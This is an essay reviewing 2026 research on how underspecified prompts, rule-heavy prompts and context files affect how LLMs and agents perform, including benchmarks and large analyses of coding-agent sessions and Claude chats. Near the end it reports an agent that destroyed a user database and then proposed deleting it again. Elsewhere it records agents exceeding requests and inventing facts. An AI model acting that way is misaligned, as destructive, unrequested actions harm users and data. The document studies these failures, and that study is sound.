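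*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on prompts with up to 160 rules. With 80 rules, no model produced a flawless reply, however the rules were formatted. This is less bad than it sounds, because a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of replies (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017).

The number of instructions a model can handle is not fixed. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) found that the much weaker GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 simple word-replacement rules with 95% accuracy. Vasileva's results probably exaggerate the difficulty of ordinary prompts, because a ban on a common letter affects every word of a text, while an instruction to mention visas affects one sentence.

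Models also still do worse when requirements are left unstated. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), the best model met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on problems such as choosing an apartment, where it had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. The problems came in pairs that differed in whether the model should act at once. Astra got both decisions right in 77% of pairs with the original prompt and in 98% when the prompt spelled out what an answer must contain.

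In the main test, Astra recognized all 720 requests that were impossible to satisfy, but none of its answers passed. Each lacked an entry that the checking program required, and the prompt had not clearly specified where to put it. Models may be good at guessing a format only when it is conventional.

Model updates still cause regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that new versions in six model families lost some of their predecessors' abilities at judging search results with the same prompt. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reported that Claude models added explanations to replies that were supposed to be only code. Neither paper compares stated with unstated requirements, so the finding that unstated ones regress almost twice as often is still based on models from 2024.

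### What developers write in context files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 context files from 1,925 public projects that used Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot. The median length was 336 to 535 words, depending on the tool. Two researchers sorted the contents of 332 files into 16 categories, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Subject | Files that cover it |
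|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Coding style and other details of implementation | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

Non-functional requirements are as easy to leave out of a context file as out of a software specification. The percentages don't show that 85% of these projects neglect security, since some may have automatic security checks or little to protect. They also don't show whether the mentions of security in the other files are useful.

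Context files tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and only about 19 deleted any. Deleting a rule is harder than adding one after an agent makes a mistake, because the developer has to judge whether the agent still needs it. Developers who have since switched models may be keeping many rules that the new model would follow by default.

### Whether context files help

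*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents attempted 300 established SWE-bench tasks and 138 new ones from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written a context file. The agents worked with no context file, a model-generated one or, on the new tasks, the developers' own.

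Generated files lowered the resolution rate by 0.5 points on the old tasks and 2 points on the new ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files increased costs by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the cost. Overviews of the project did not help them find the right files sooner, presumably because the agents could search for themselves.

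Context files had little chance to improve the results in this experiment. A model had rewritten each of the new tasks into a detailed description, with sections for the expected behaviour and a precise specification. Most real requests contain little beyond a problem statement, so a context file might have more to add to them. Many context files also exist to make the code fit a team's habits, but the tests checked only whether the program worked, so an agent could ignore all of those habits and still pass.

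*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. But with only 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point improvement almost half the time. A closer look at near misses showed that the agents had mostly failed for lack of skill, which no fact in the file could have fixed. For example, one task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made it retry after a failure instead.

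One line did seem to help. A project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and attempts with the file took 23% less time. Only five tasks came from this project, so the differences could be due to chance, but the warning plausibly helped, since an agent can't tell that a test suite is slow until it has run it.

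This may also explain why *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that context files reduced running time and output by about 20%, while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. An agent does less work when its context file includes a warning about a slow step, and more when the file includes an instruction to do more testing.

### When another requirement is worth stating

The earlier rule for one-off requests compared the effort of writing and reading a detail with the expected cost of a wrong guess. A prompt with many requirements has a further cost, because each new line makes the others less reliable. Let s be the chance that the model meets a requirement if the prompt states it, u the chance if it does not, and w how much the requirement matters compared with the others. If the prompt already contains n requirements and a new one lowers the success rate of each by d, the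 line is worth adding when

w × (s − u) > n × d

GPT-4o's success rate fell by about 14 points as the number of requirements rose from one to 19, or roughly 0.8 points for each addition. Adding a line to a prompt with ten requirements should therefore cause about eight more failures on those ten per hundred replies. Stating an average requirement adds about 23 successes, which easily justifies the line. Asking for a friendly tone that the model would adopt 98% of the time anyway adds at most two, so the prompt is better without it. A visa warning that the model would include equally often may still be worth stating if omitting it is ten times as bad as missing another requirement. Newer models presumably lose less with each added requirement, which favours longer prompts, but many of them also meet more requirements without being told, which favours shorter ones.

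Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested what kind of detail helps by having 72 people with some training in requirements write a Python program with GPT-4o, such as one that suggests free meeting times. One group started right away. A second first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria and constraints, and failed only 8.7% fewer hidden tests than the first. A third failed 47.2% fewer after also having to list edge cases, forbidden behaviour, conditions that must always hold and rules for choosing between valid results.

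The researchers designed the hidden tests around much the same categories as the longer template, which probably enlarged its advantage. But participants still had to decide for themselves what should happen when, say, two meetings overlapped, and some might never have considered the question without the template. People without such a template overestimated how well their program worked by about 23 points, while those who used it were more cautious, even though their programs were better.

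For research agents, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that leaving out the scope of a question or obscuring its technical terms usually hurt the answer more than leaving out the user's preferences. If the request has to be short, the scope should take priority over preferences.

Adding a requirement to a prompt can also do harm when the rule is too broad. Anthropic used to instruct Claude Code to write no comments in code by default, but now leaves more such choices to the model's judgment because strong guidance was not always right. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming task but succeeded after the task was made less specific. Some of those results might have changed on a second attempt anyway, and because the cases were chosen for their success, they don't show how often the same edits made results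 worse.

Developers of coding agents can partly avoid the trade-off by showing the agent a rule only when it applies. OpenAI's *harness engineering* reports that one big context file crowded out the task and the relevant documents, and recommends giving the agent a map instead of a manual. Anthropic's documentation advises keeping each context file under 200 lines and moving specialized rules into separate files that load only when the agent works on the matching part of the project. A rule about payment security then doesn't distract the agent while it corrects a help page. The travel adviser's developer could likewise add the line about visas only when the user's destination is abroad.

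## Everyday requests to assistants that can act

People who ask an assistant to plan a trip, prepare slides or change a phone setting usually lack the tests and error messages that help programmers notice when a request has left something out. Researchers also know less about how people write these everyday requests than about how programmers write theirs, and the largest body of evidence comes from chats rather than agent runs.

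### What people state in chats with Claude

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for eleven useful habits in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. A model marked each habit as present or absent in each conversation. The most common by far was refining the result over several messages, which appeared in 85.7% of conversations. Those conversations showed an average of 2.67 of the other ten habits, compared with 1.33 in the rest. The overall average was about 2.5 of the ten, so each of these habits was absent, on average, from about three-quarters of conversations. Users told Claude how to work with them, for example by asking it to push back on wrong assumptions, in only 30% of conversations.

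People gave more direction in the 12.3% of conversations that produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool:

| What the user did | Difference when there was an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Refined the result | +9.7 points |
| Noticed that Claude lacked some context | −5.2 points |
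| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

People who want a finished product say more about what it should be, but they notice less often that Claude is missing information. This may be because they trust a polished result too readily. Anthropic also suggests that they may test the product outside the chat, or that factual accuracy may matter less in tasks like designing a screen.

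Anthropic describes users as giving the extra direction at the outset, but its method cannot show when they gave it. A user who specified the format only after seeing a bad first draft counts the same as one who specified it in the first message. The sample also left out conversations without several exchanges, and long conversations give people more chances to show any habit, so the figures probably overstate how much people specify.

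### How rarely beginners specify constraints

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, examined what students contributed to their own prompts. The 105 students were in a first-year University of Sydney software engineering course that assumed no programming experience. They built an app with tools that need little or no code, and submitted a weekly journal of their AI use, which could not lower their marks. The journals contained 962 prompts.

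| What the student did in the prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Asked a general question, such as "What is a primary key?" | 25.1% |
| Set out alternatives or constraints for the AI to explore | 23.6% |
| Asked for one component, without the wider system's constraints | 17.9% |
| Passed on the task and added nothing | 15.8% |
| Showed something they had built and asked what was wrong with it | 12.4% |
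| Asked for something and specified the constraints it must satisfy | 5.3% |

The 5.3% in the last row is misleadingly low because it counts general questions, which need no constraints. Of the 223 prompts in the two rows where students asked for a component, 23% specified constraints. The line between the second and last rows is also unclear. Both researchers coded a sample of 261 prompts, and in 29 cases one chose "alternatives or constraints to explore" where the other chose "specified the constraints". If the second researcher had coded every prompt, the 5.3% would probably have been nearer 15%.

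Even so, most students who asked for a component did not say what the rest of their system required of it, although the course had taught them to include examples, output formats and success criteria. Shakiba and Chaffey suggest that the students did not yet know enough to follow this advice. To write a useful constraint for a volunteer database, a student has to know that one volunteer can have several assignments, and that this affects the design. The prompts can't show whether students lacked this knowledge or left it out.

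Students may not notice the gap. For *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks*, Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 234 students, who were generally confident that they gave an AI the relevant context. These were different students, and nobody checked their prompts, but the experiments on overconfidence give little reason to trust such answers.

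### First-time users of Operator and Manus

The 31 participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* worked with Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two agents that could browse the web and control a computer. Each participant spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, thinking aloud as they worked. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional growth. Twenty of the participants used generative AI daily or almost daily.

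Participants had little idea what the agents could do, and they both underestimated and overestimated them. One thought he had to supply source material for his slides, and was pleased when the agent did the research itself. Others thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first, and the agent treated it as the whole job. A participant who expected Operator to make slides by itself was annoyed when it asked her to sign in to Google Slides: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me".

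The agents guessed wrong about the users too. One man asked for a slide deck about bats and got a series of photographs with hardly any text. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," he said. An experienced traveller got basic advice about currency and whether to smile in public. Neither had told the agent how much they knew. A friend would have known already, and a travel agent would probably have asked. Another participant complained that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two.

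Users sometimes blamed their wording for failures it had not caused. Of the 31 participants, 14 encountered at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, in some cases perhaps because a slide-making website had blocked automated visitors. Participants assumed that the agent had not understood them and kept rewriting their prompts until the interviewer stepped in. A user's belief that the agent would have succeeded "if I were more specific" is therefore weak evidence that the request was at fault.

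The study was exploratory and doesn't report how common most of these problems were. The agents date from 2025, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT. Participants generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and rated the agents' usability from "okay" to "best imaginable".

### A phone assistant that has to notice what nobody mentioned

*Implicit Intelligence* tests whether an agent can find unstated requirements for itself. It has 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, in four groups:

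- Context (70 scenarios): someone turns on Do Not Disturb at a medical appointment, but emergency contacts still need to get through.
- Irreversible risk (56): "delete old documents" should not include active projects or files with no backup.
- Privacy (46): an email thread for a new vendor contains internal comments about pricing.
- Accessibility (33): a user who wants to video-call a grandmother has poor eyesight and needs larger text.

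The agent receives the request and a list of apps and settings, but must query a setting to learn its value. It cannot ask the user anything. A language model simulates the phone by following a script for each action. A second model checks the final state and the agent's actions against a list of requirements.

In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. An agent can satisfy every requirement as follows:

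1. It lists the audio devices and finds that the phone has never paired with the colleague's AirPods.
2. It pairs and connects them. Taken literally, the request is now complete.
3. It checks the audio settings. The sound is in stereo, so each person would hear only one channel, and the balance is far to the right, so the left earbud would be much quieter.
4. It switches to mono, which sends the full sound to both earbuds, and centres the balance.
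5. It restarts the podcast, because switching to mono paused it.

GPT-5 did all of this in eight actions. Across eleven models, 89% switched to mono, but only 11% also centred the balance.

The best of the 16 models in the original paper, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. GPT-5 did so in 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.1 did so in only 20.5%. GPT-5.2 Pro met 72.7% of the requirements in an average scenario, so many of its failures were partial.

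Claude Opus 4.6 leads the 30 models on the *Implicit Intelligence* leaderboard with 53.2%. Labelbox, the data company behind the test, updated the leaderboard on March 10, 2026, before the strongest models of late 2026 came out, and those may do considerably better. It's unclear whether more reasoning helps, because the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.5 points with extended thinking, while the leaderboard reports a gain of 18.2%.

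These scores don't measure how often assistants fail ordinary requests, because the authors selected the scenarios for difficulty. One model drafted each scenario, another attempted it, and the first revised it until the attempt failed or the tries ran out. After human editing, the authors kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. This excluded tasks that all the models got right, which may include most of what people ask a phone to do.

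### Whether users would want what the authors expect

An author and two independent experts had to agree on every scenario, and the experts checked that its requirements reflected shared expectations rather than one person's habits. Nobody asked ordinary users, and the authors acknowledge that their own perspectives shaped the scenarios and that expectations may differ with culture, age and technical background.

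Some of the requirements are hard to dispute. In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture, and the sound is playing through an Apple TV in Room 204. Most agents turned on captions on the iPhone. Anyone asking for captions would want them on the screen showing the lecture, and the agent could have found that screen with a single query. Eight models failed to make this kind of check in 73% of their attempts at scenarios of this type. This is good evidence that the agents misread the request, since the user had no reason to mention the screen.

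Other requirements depend more on the authors' judgment. In one scenario, the agent sends a youth team's roster to a tournament organizer. The authors expect it to remove home addresses and parents' phone numbers but keep an emergency contact, though a child's emergency contact is often a parent's phone number. Some organizers also need addresses to check eligibility. In another, a user in Kenya has a phone set to Swahili, which its live captions don't support, and the agent has to choose British English. The authors concede that this may test knowledge of iOS more than an understanding of the user.

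In the AirPods scenario, someone whose balance is far to the right may have put it there because they hear badly in the left ear. The agent passes if it centres the balance and never restores it, and under the scenario's rules, the next device to connect inherits the new settings. The user could put in their own AirPods the next day and find the sound wrong. Yet in other scenarios, failing to restore a temporary change counts as a mistake.

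Small disagreements add up when an agent has to meet every requirement. Suppose a scenario has four requirements and 90% of users would want each one, independently. About 66% of users would want all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). An agent that did exactly what each user wanted would miss at least one of the four requirements about a third of the time.

A better test would start from what users did. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test of map assistants, compares real users' short queries with reconstructions of their full needs, and labels each unstated need as a firm constraint or a preference. It keeps only needs that an agent could infer from the information it has. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, also covers needs that an agent cannot infer. It separates details that the user's history reveals, such as whether they usually take the train, from details of the present occasion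 that the agent has to ask about, such as whether they have a heavy suitcase today. It is fairer to criticize an agent for not knowing about the train habit than for not knowing about the suitcase.

### Blurring a request or leaving part of it out

In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues controlled more tightly which information was missing. Of its 48 tasks, 23 involve reports, documents, communication or planning, such as sorting email, assigning seats or scheduling a holiday. Each task has one complete request and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are vague or missing. The percentages are again the share of runs that finished the task within its constraints. For complete requests, that share was 76.5%.

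| | Blurred | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: count the lines in a file | "Pick a suitable summary" of the file (25.0%) | Names the file but not what to do with it (12.5%) |
| Context: write a sales report from one authoritative source | Refers only to the "available task sources" (27.8%) | Names neither the source nor how to submit the report (19.4%) |
| Constraints: schedule a meeting without opening protected files | Forbids only "clearly" secret material (33.7%) | Forbids nothing (0.0%) |

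The examples come from single tasks, while the percentages are averages over all 48.

Several of these failures are the writer's fault. One request tells the agent to pick a suitable summary, but the intended answer is a line count, so an agent that writes a good paragraph about the file fails. The study of battalion commanders had the same problem, since a response could be sensible without matching the expected one. The meeting request without constraints tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which includes the protected files, so an agent that opens them is following instructions. The zero is therefore partly the result of the requester permitting the wrong thing, rather than forgetting to forbid it.

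Blurred context led agents to use 69% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than a complete request did, the largest increase for any gap, probably because they had to find and compare several possible sources.

Missing information did more damage than blurred information in all three rows, but for goals the order might reverse if someone answered the agents' questions. Agents asked for clarification in 32% of runs with a missing goal and only 13% with a blurred one. Huang and colleagues estimate that with full answers, success would be 31.6% for blurred goals and 36.6% for missing ones. This assumes that an agent would then do as well as it did with the complete request. If the estimate is roughly right, a vague goal can be worse than none because the agent treats it as enough to act on, much as human listeners do with a message they nearly understand.

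### Differences between models and the software around them

Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its context and connects it to its tools, so two products built on the same model can behave differently. These are the success rates, averaged over the harnesses for each model and over the models for each harness:

| | Complete requests | Six incomplete versions |
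|---|---|---|
| **Model** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 20% |
| **Harness** | | |
| Codex | 81% | 22% |
| NanoBot | 80% | 16% |
| NullClaw | 76% | 20% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 21% |

The two GPT models performed best on complete requests and worst on incomplete ones. The order of the models stays the same when the estimates credit agents for their questions, so marks lost for stopping to ask don't fully explain the GPT models' low scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro might have scored higher with more time, since it reached the five-minute limit before finishing in 17.5% of its runs with incomplete requests.

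The ranking of the harnesses depends on whether someone answers the agent's questions. NullClaw, which led to far more questions than the others, was 2.3 points behind Codex in the actual runs but would have been 6.4 points ahead if the questions had been answered. The best harness also varies with the model. NanoBot had the lowest average, yet GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest success rate of the 20 combinations, at 30.6%, while GPT-5.6 Luna in NanoBot had a rate of 4.9%. Testing a model in one product is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle the same vague request in another.

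A vague request that works once may well fail the next time. Agents attempted each request three times. When the goal was vague, they succeeded at least once in 39.7% of cases but all three times in only 10.8%. For complete requests, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%.

Asking questions helps less if the agent asks before it knows what matters. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks in which they could question the customer. Average accuracy fell from 51.8% when the request left at most one requirement implicit to 27.2% when it left three or more. Adding stated requirements did not have this effect, so shoppers can list what they want with little risk of lowering accuracy. GPT models typically asked almost immediately, while Claude Opus and two other models searched 15 to 17 times and asked in only 10 to 20% of tasks, usually past the halfway point. The models that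 asked early did no better on the hidden requirements. An agent that hasn't looked at any tents can ask about the budget, but it has no reason to ask whether the customer will carry the tent up a mountain until it sees that the cheapest one weighs nine kilograms.

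## How much misinterpretation starts with the user's request

When researchers delete part of a request and the agent then fails, they know what caused the failure. In ordinary use, someone has to read the conversation afterwards and decide whether the user said too little or the agent misread the request. Two research teams had language models judge this in large collections of real conversations. One team attributed about 15% of breakdowns to underspecified instructions. The other attributed about 19% of difficulties to the user's request alone, and another 42% to the request and the model together. Much of the difference arises because the teams counted different things.

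### Finding breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined newer SpecStory logs with the SWE-chat collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions. (Ningzhi Tang also led *Programming by Chat*.) They counted a breakdown only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did. GPT-5.4 processed the logs in three passes:

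1. It read each session as a whole and wrote a short account of every breakdown, with quotations. A complaint in message 8 may make sense only beside an instruction in message 3.
2. It checked each account against its quotations and discarded those the quotations did not support.
3. It labelled what went wrong, why, what it cost and whether anyone fixed it.

The second pass discarded 46% of the 29,896 accounts. In about two-fifths of the discarded accounts, the model had mostly criticized the agent for things the developer never complained about. In the rest, it had relied on facts the log did not show. For example, it assumed an agent had not edited a file, although the edit could have happened outside the chat. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 accounts and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

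This count is conservative. Command-line sessions had about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages, while Baumann and colleagues classified 39% of prompts in SWE-chat as pushback. One breakdown can draw several complaints, but the stricter standard of evidence for counting breakdowns probably explains part of the difference.

### How often the request was the cause

GPT-5.4 gave most breakdowns a single cause and about 6% of them two, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

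| Cause | All sessions | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| The instruction was underspecified | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| The agent acted before it knew enough about the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
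| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| The agent's defaults overrode a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

GPT-5.4 attributed 58% of breakdowns to the agent alone. The largest category is partly a catch-all, since the model used it when an agent disobeyed a clear instruction and no more specific reason applied.

One developer asked "could we paginate?" about a page of trending memes. The agent made the page load more memes as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Continuous scrolling and separate pages are both common ways to divide up a long list, and the request could have meant either.

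The pagination case is an example of misread intent, a type of breakdown that made up 26.95% of the total. In 44.10% of these cases, GPT-5.4 traced the misreading to a gap in the request, so the share of all breakdowns that were misreadings of this kind is

26.95% × 44.10% ≈ 12%

In another 15% of all breakdowns, the agent misread the developer but GPT-5.4 did not attribute this to a gap in the request. In one of these, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

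The definitions make this division unclear. The instructions to GPT-5.4 described misread intent as a case where the request "left interpretive room" and the agent filled it incorrectly. Read literally, this description means that every misreading involved a gap in the request. If we count all the misreadings and add the 3.5% of breakdowns where a gap led to another kind of fault, the share of breakdowns that began with a gap rises from 15% to about 30%.

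The undetermined cases also matter. GPT-5.4 could not combine "cannot determine" with another cause, so we can set those cases aside by simple division:

15.36 / (100 − 26.85) ≈ 21%

This assumes that the undetermined breakdowns had the same mix of causes as the others, which is doubtful. Nearly half of the faulty-code cases had no determinable cause, and a case counts as faulty code only if the agent understood the task correctly, so a vague request is unlikely to explain those. Based on the study's labels, the true share is therefore probably between 15% and 21%, though it could be as high as 42% if every undetermined case began with a gap in the request.

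### Editor and command-line sessions

Excluding the undetermined cases, underspecified instructions account for 25% of breakdowns in editors and 14% on the command line. Failures to follow a clear instruction account for 42% in editors and 63% on the command line.

The higher figure for the command line doesn't mean that those agents disobeyed more often. Breakdowns of all kinds were less frequent there, at 5.1 per 100 user messages compared with 13.2 in editors. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives a rough comparison:

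| Breakdowns per 100 user messages | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified instruction | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Clear instruction not followed | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Command-line agents also tend to do more work per message, which makes their lower rates more impressive. But the two groups of sessions involved different agents and different tasks, and the command-line sessions were mostly more recent. Tang and colleagues found differences in the same direction when they compared only the SpecStory sessions, so the choice of collection can't fully explain the gap, though differences in agents, tasks and dates still might.

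Stating more rules also shifts breakdowns from one row to the other. An unwanted deployment can count as a gap in the request if the developer never said that the agent must ask before deploying, but it counts as disobedience if the developer did. People who delegate larger tasks on the command line may simply write more rules that an agent can break.

Breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Within each type of session, misread intent accounted for roughly the same share of breakdowns throughout, so agents seem to have improved at reading intent about as fast as they improved overall. Violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share.

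### Difficulties in 249,834 chats with Claude

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026, in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a study from Stanford's SALT Lab. The lab was one of the outside groups that used Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool. The sample excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agentic products, so the study is evidence about chats.

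A model checked each conversation for "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", including wrong answers, unmet expectations and repeated clarification. It found some in 49.7% of conversations, then labeled the main source in each.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| The model | 38.6% | 19.2% |
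| Both | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Nearly all the friction blamed on users alone came from underspecified requests; 0.6 percentage points came from users trying to misuse the model. Friction blamed on the model alone came mostly from things it could not do (28.5%) and invented facts (8.3%). When both were blamed, the user had typically left something out and the model had then misread the request.

Users therefore had some part in 61% of the conversations with friction, and the model in 81%. Users were solely responsible for less than a fifth. People can use these results to blame either vague requests or the model, depending on which figure they cite.

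Requests were often vague. Their precision averaged 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the most common score was 2, defined as a general direction that "lacks precision". Requests for high-stakes tasks, such as a contract or a regulatory filing, were only about a fifth more precise than those for trivial tasks, but the conversations were almost twice as long (12.4 turns compared with 6.5). People with more at stake apparently relied more on further messages than on a more precise request.

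When users repaired a misunderstanding directly, for example by correcting the model or supplying more information, the friction led to progress in 61.8% of conversations. Rewording the same request was less successful, possibly because new wording does not supply a missing fact. But users chose how to respond, and they may have reworded requests mainly when the model could not do the task at all.

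### What happens when the model has to name a culprit

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers about questions that force a model to put every conversation in a category. If Claude has to classify every user's attitude to running, it might infer that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit still and therefore dislikes running. Similarly, if Claude has to name a problem in each conversation and cannot answer "no issues", the results will overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or first filtering for relevant conversations.

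Shao and colleagues used both safeguards, so the warning does not directly discredit their finding that half of the conversations contained friction. But their filter included any conversation with a moment of difficulty, whether or not the user minded, and even a sensible clarifying question from the model could have added to the count.

The warning applies more strongly to their figures on causes. For each conversation that passed the filter, the model had to assign the cause to the user's side, the AI's side or both, and its instructions included no option for unclear causes. GPT-5.4 had that option in the coding study and used it for more than a quarter of breakdowns. Some of the 42% labeled "both" may therefore be cases in which the cause was unclear.

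The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. For each question, the Stanford researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, the public collection of chats. The initial accuracy was 56%. They then revised the questions until the model got all the sampled conversations right, so the perfect score shows only that the questions fitted that sample. Even on ten fresh conversations, a model with a true accuracy of 74% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The researchers could not check the labels on the Claude conversations because nobody could read those conversations.

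### What it means to say that the user caused a failure

People also find these causes hard to judge. Two members of Tang's team independently labelled 100 breakdowns and chose exactly the same cause, or pair of causes, for 65% of them. Random labels in the proportions shown in the table of causes would have matched about 25% of the time, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The two researchers then settled their differences by discussion, and GPT-5.4 matched the agreed labels in 72% of cases.

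Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with GPT-5.4 on the cause of only 60% of breakdowns. When the researchers asked for each kind of label in a separate prompt, instead of all in one, only 61% of the causes matched the original labels. Tang and colleagues argue that isolated errors matter little to the overall distribution, but that is true only if the errors roughly cancel out, with gaps in the request mistaken for disobedience about as often as the reverse. Nobody has shown that they do, so the 15.36% figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

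More careful reading would not remove all of the disagreement, because many breakdowns have two causes. The developer could have prevented the pagination problem by writing "with numbered pages", and the agent could have prevented it by asking which kind the developer wanted. Choosing one of them as the cause means deciding whose job it was to prevent the problem.

A gap in a request also does no harm by itself. The coding study counts a gap as the cause of a breakdown only if the agent filled it incorrectly and the developer objected. In *RealSWE*, few real bug-fix requests described the desired behaviour, but adding that description did not change the outcome for most bugs. So almost every request could have a gap even if gaps cause only a small share of breakdowns.

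For the same reason, the share depends as much on the agent as on the user. Suppose two agents receive the same 100 requests, each with a gap, and users object to half of the wrong guesses. Suppose also that each agent causes 35 other breakdowns through its own mistakes.

| Invented figures | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 60 | 80 |
| Finds out by looking or asking | 10 | 12 |
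| Guesses wrong | 30 | 8 |
| Wrong guesses the user objects to | 15 | 4 |
| Other breakdowns | 35 | 35 |
| Share of breakdowns due to gaps | 30% | 10% |

The users wrote identical requests, but the share of breakdowns that a study would trace to them fell by two-thirds.

Whether a missing detail counts as the user's mistake also depends on what the agent could have found out. One developer asked an agent to deploy the latest code, and the agent wrote a command using the syntax of the wrong command-line program. The developer had not named the program, but GPT-5.4 did not call the request underspecified, and few people would, because the agent could have checked which one the computer used. Leaving out such details is ordinary delegation, like most of what Anthropic saw in Claude Code sessions.

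In a more serious case, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the settings of the system that held the user accounts, which destroyed existing data. After the developer complained, it proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again. GPT-5.4 classified the breakdown as a failure to follow a clear instruction, but in the quoted messages from before the first deletion, the developer never told the agent to keep the data. That requirement was unstated until the developer complained, so only the second attempt went against something the developer had said.

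The first deletion was the agent's fault even though the developer hadn't written "do not delete our users", because almost anyone would want that and the agent should have known it. The pagination request is different because a reasonable developer could have wanted either design. A workable rule is to blame the request when a competent reader, after checking everything available, would still have had to guess. Even then, the agent shares the responsibility if a wrong guess would cause serious problems and it could have asked.

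### Failures that users never mention

The coding study includes only breakdowns that developers complained about, so it misses faults that they quietly fixed or never noticed. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide some kinds of failure more than others, since people tend to object when an agent breaks a rule but may correct a small bug themselves. It probably hides some gaps in requests too, because a developer who realizes that they forgot a detail may add it in the next message without complaining.

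Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure what complaints miss. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, in which people talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Three models marked signs of trouble in each conversation, such as an answer given without a needed clarification, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged from those signs whether the conversation had failed. It found failures in 63% of conversations:

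| Did the user show that something was wrong? | Failed conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Yes | 7,632 | 12% |

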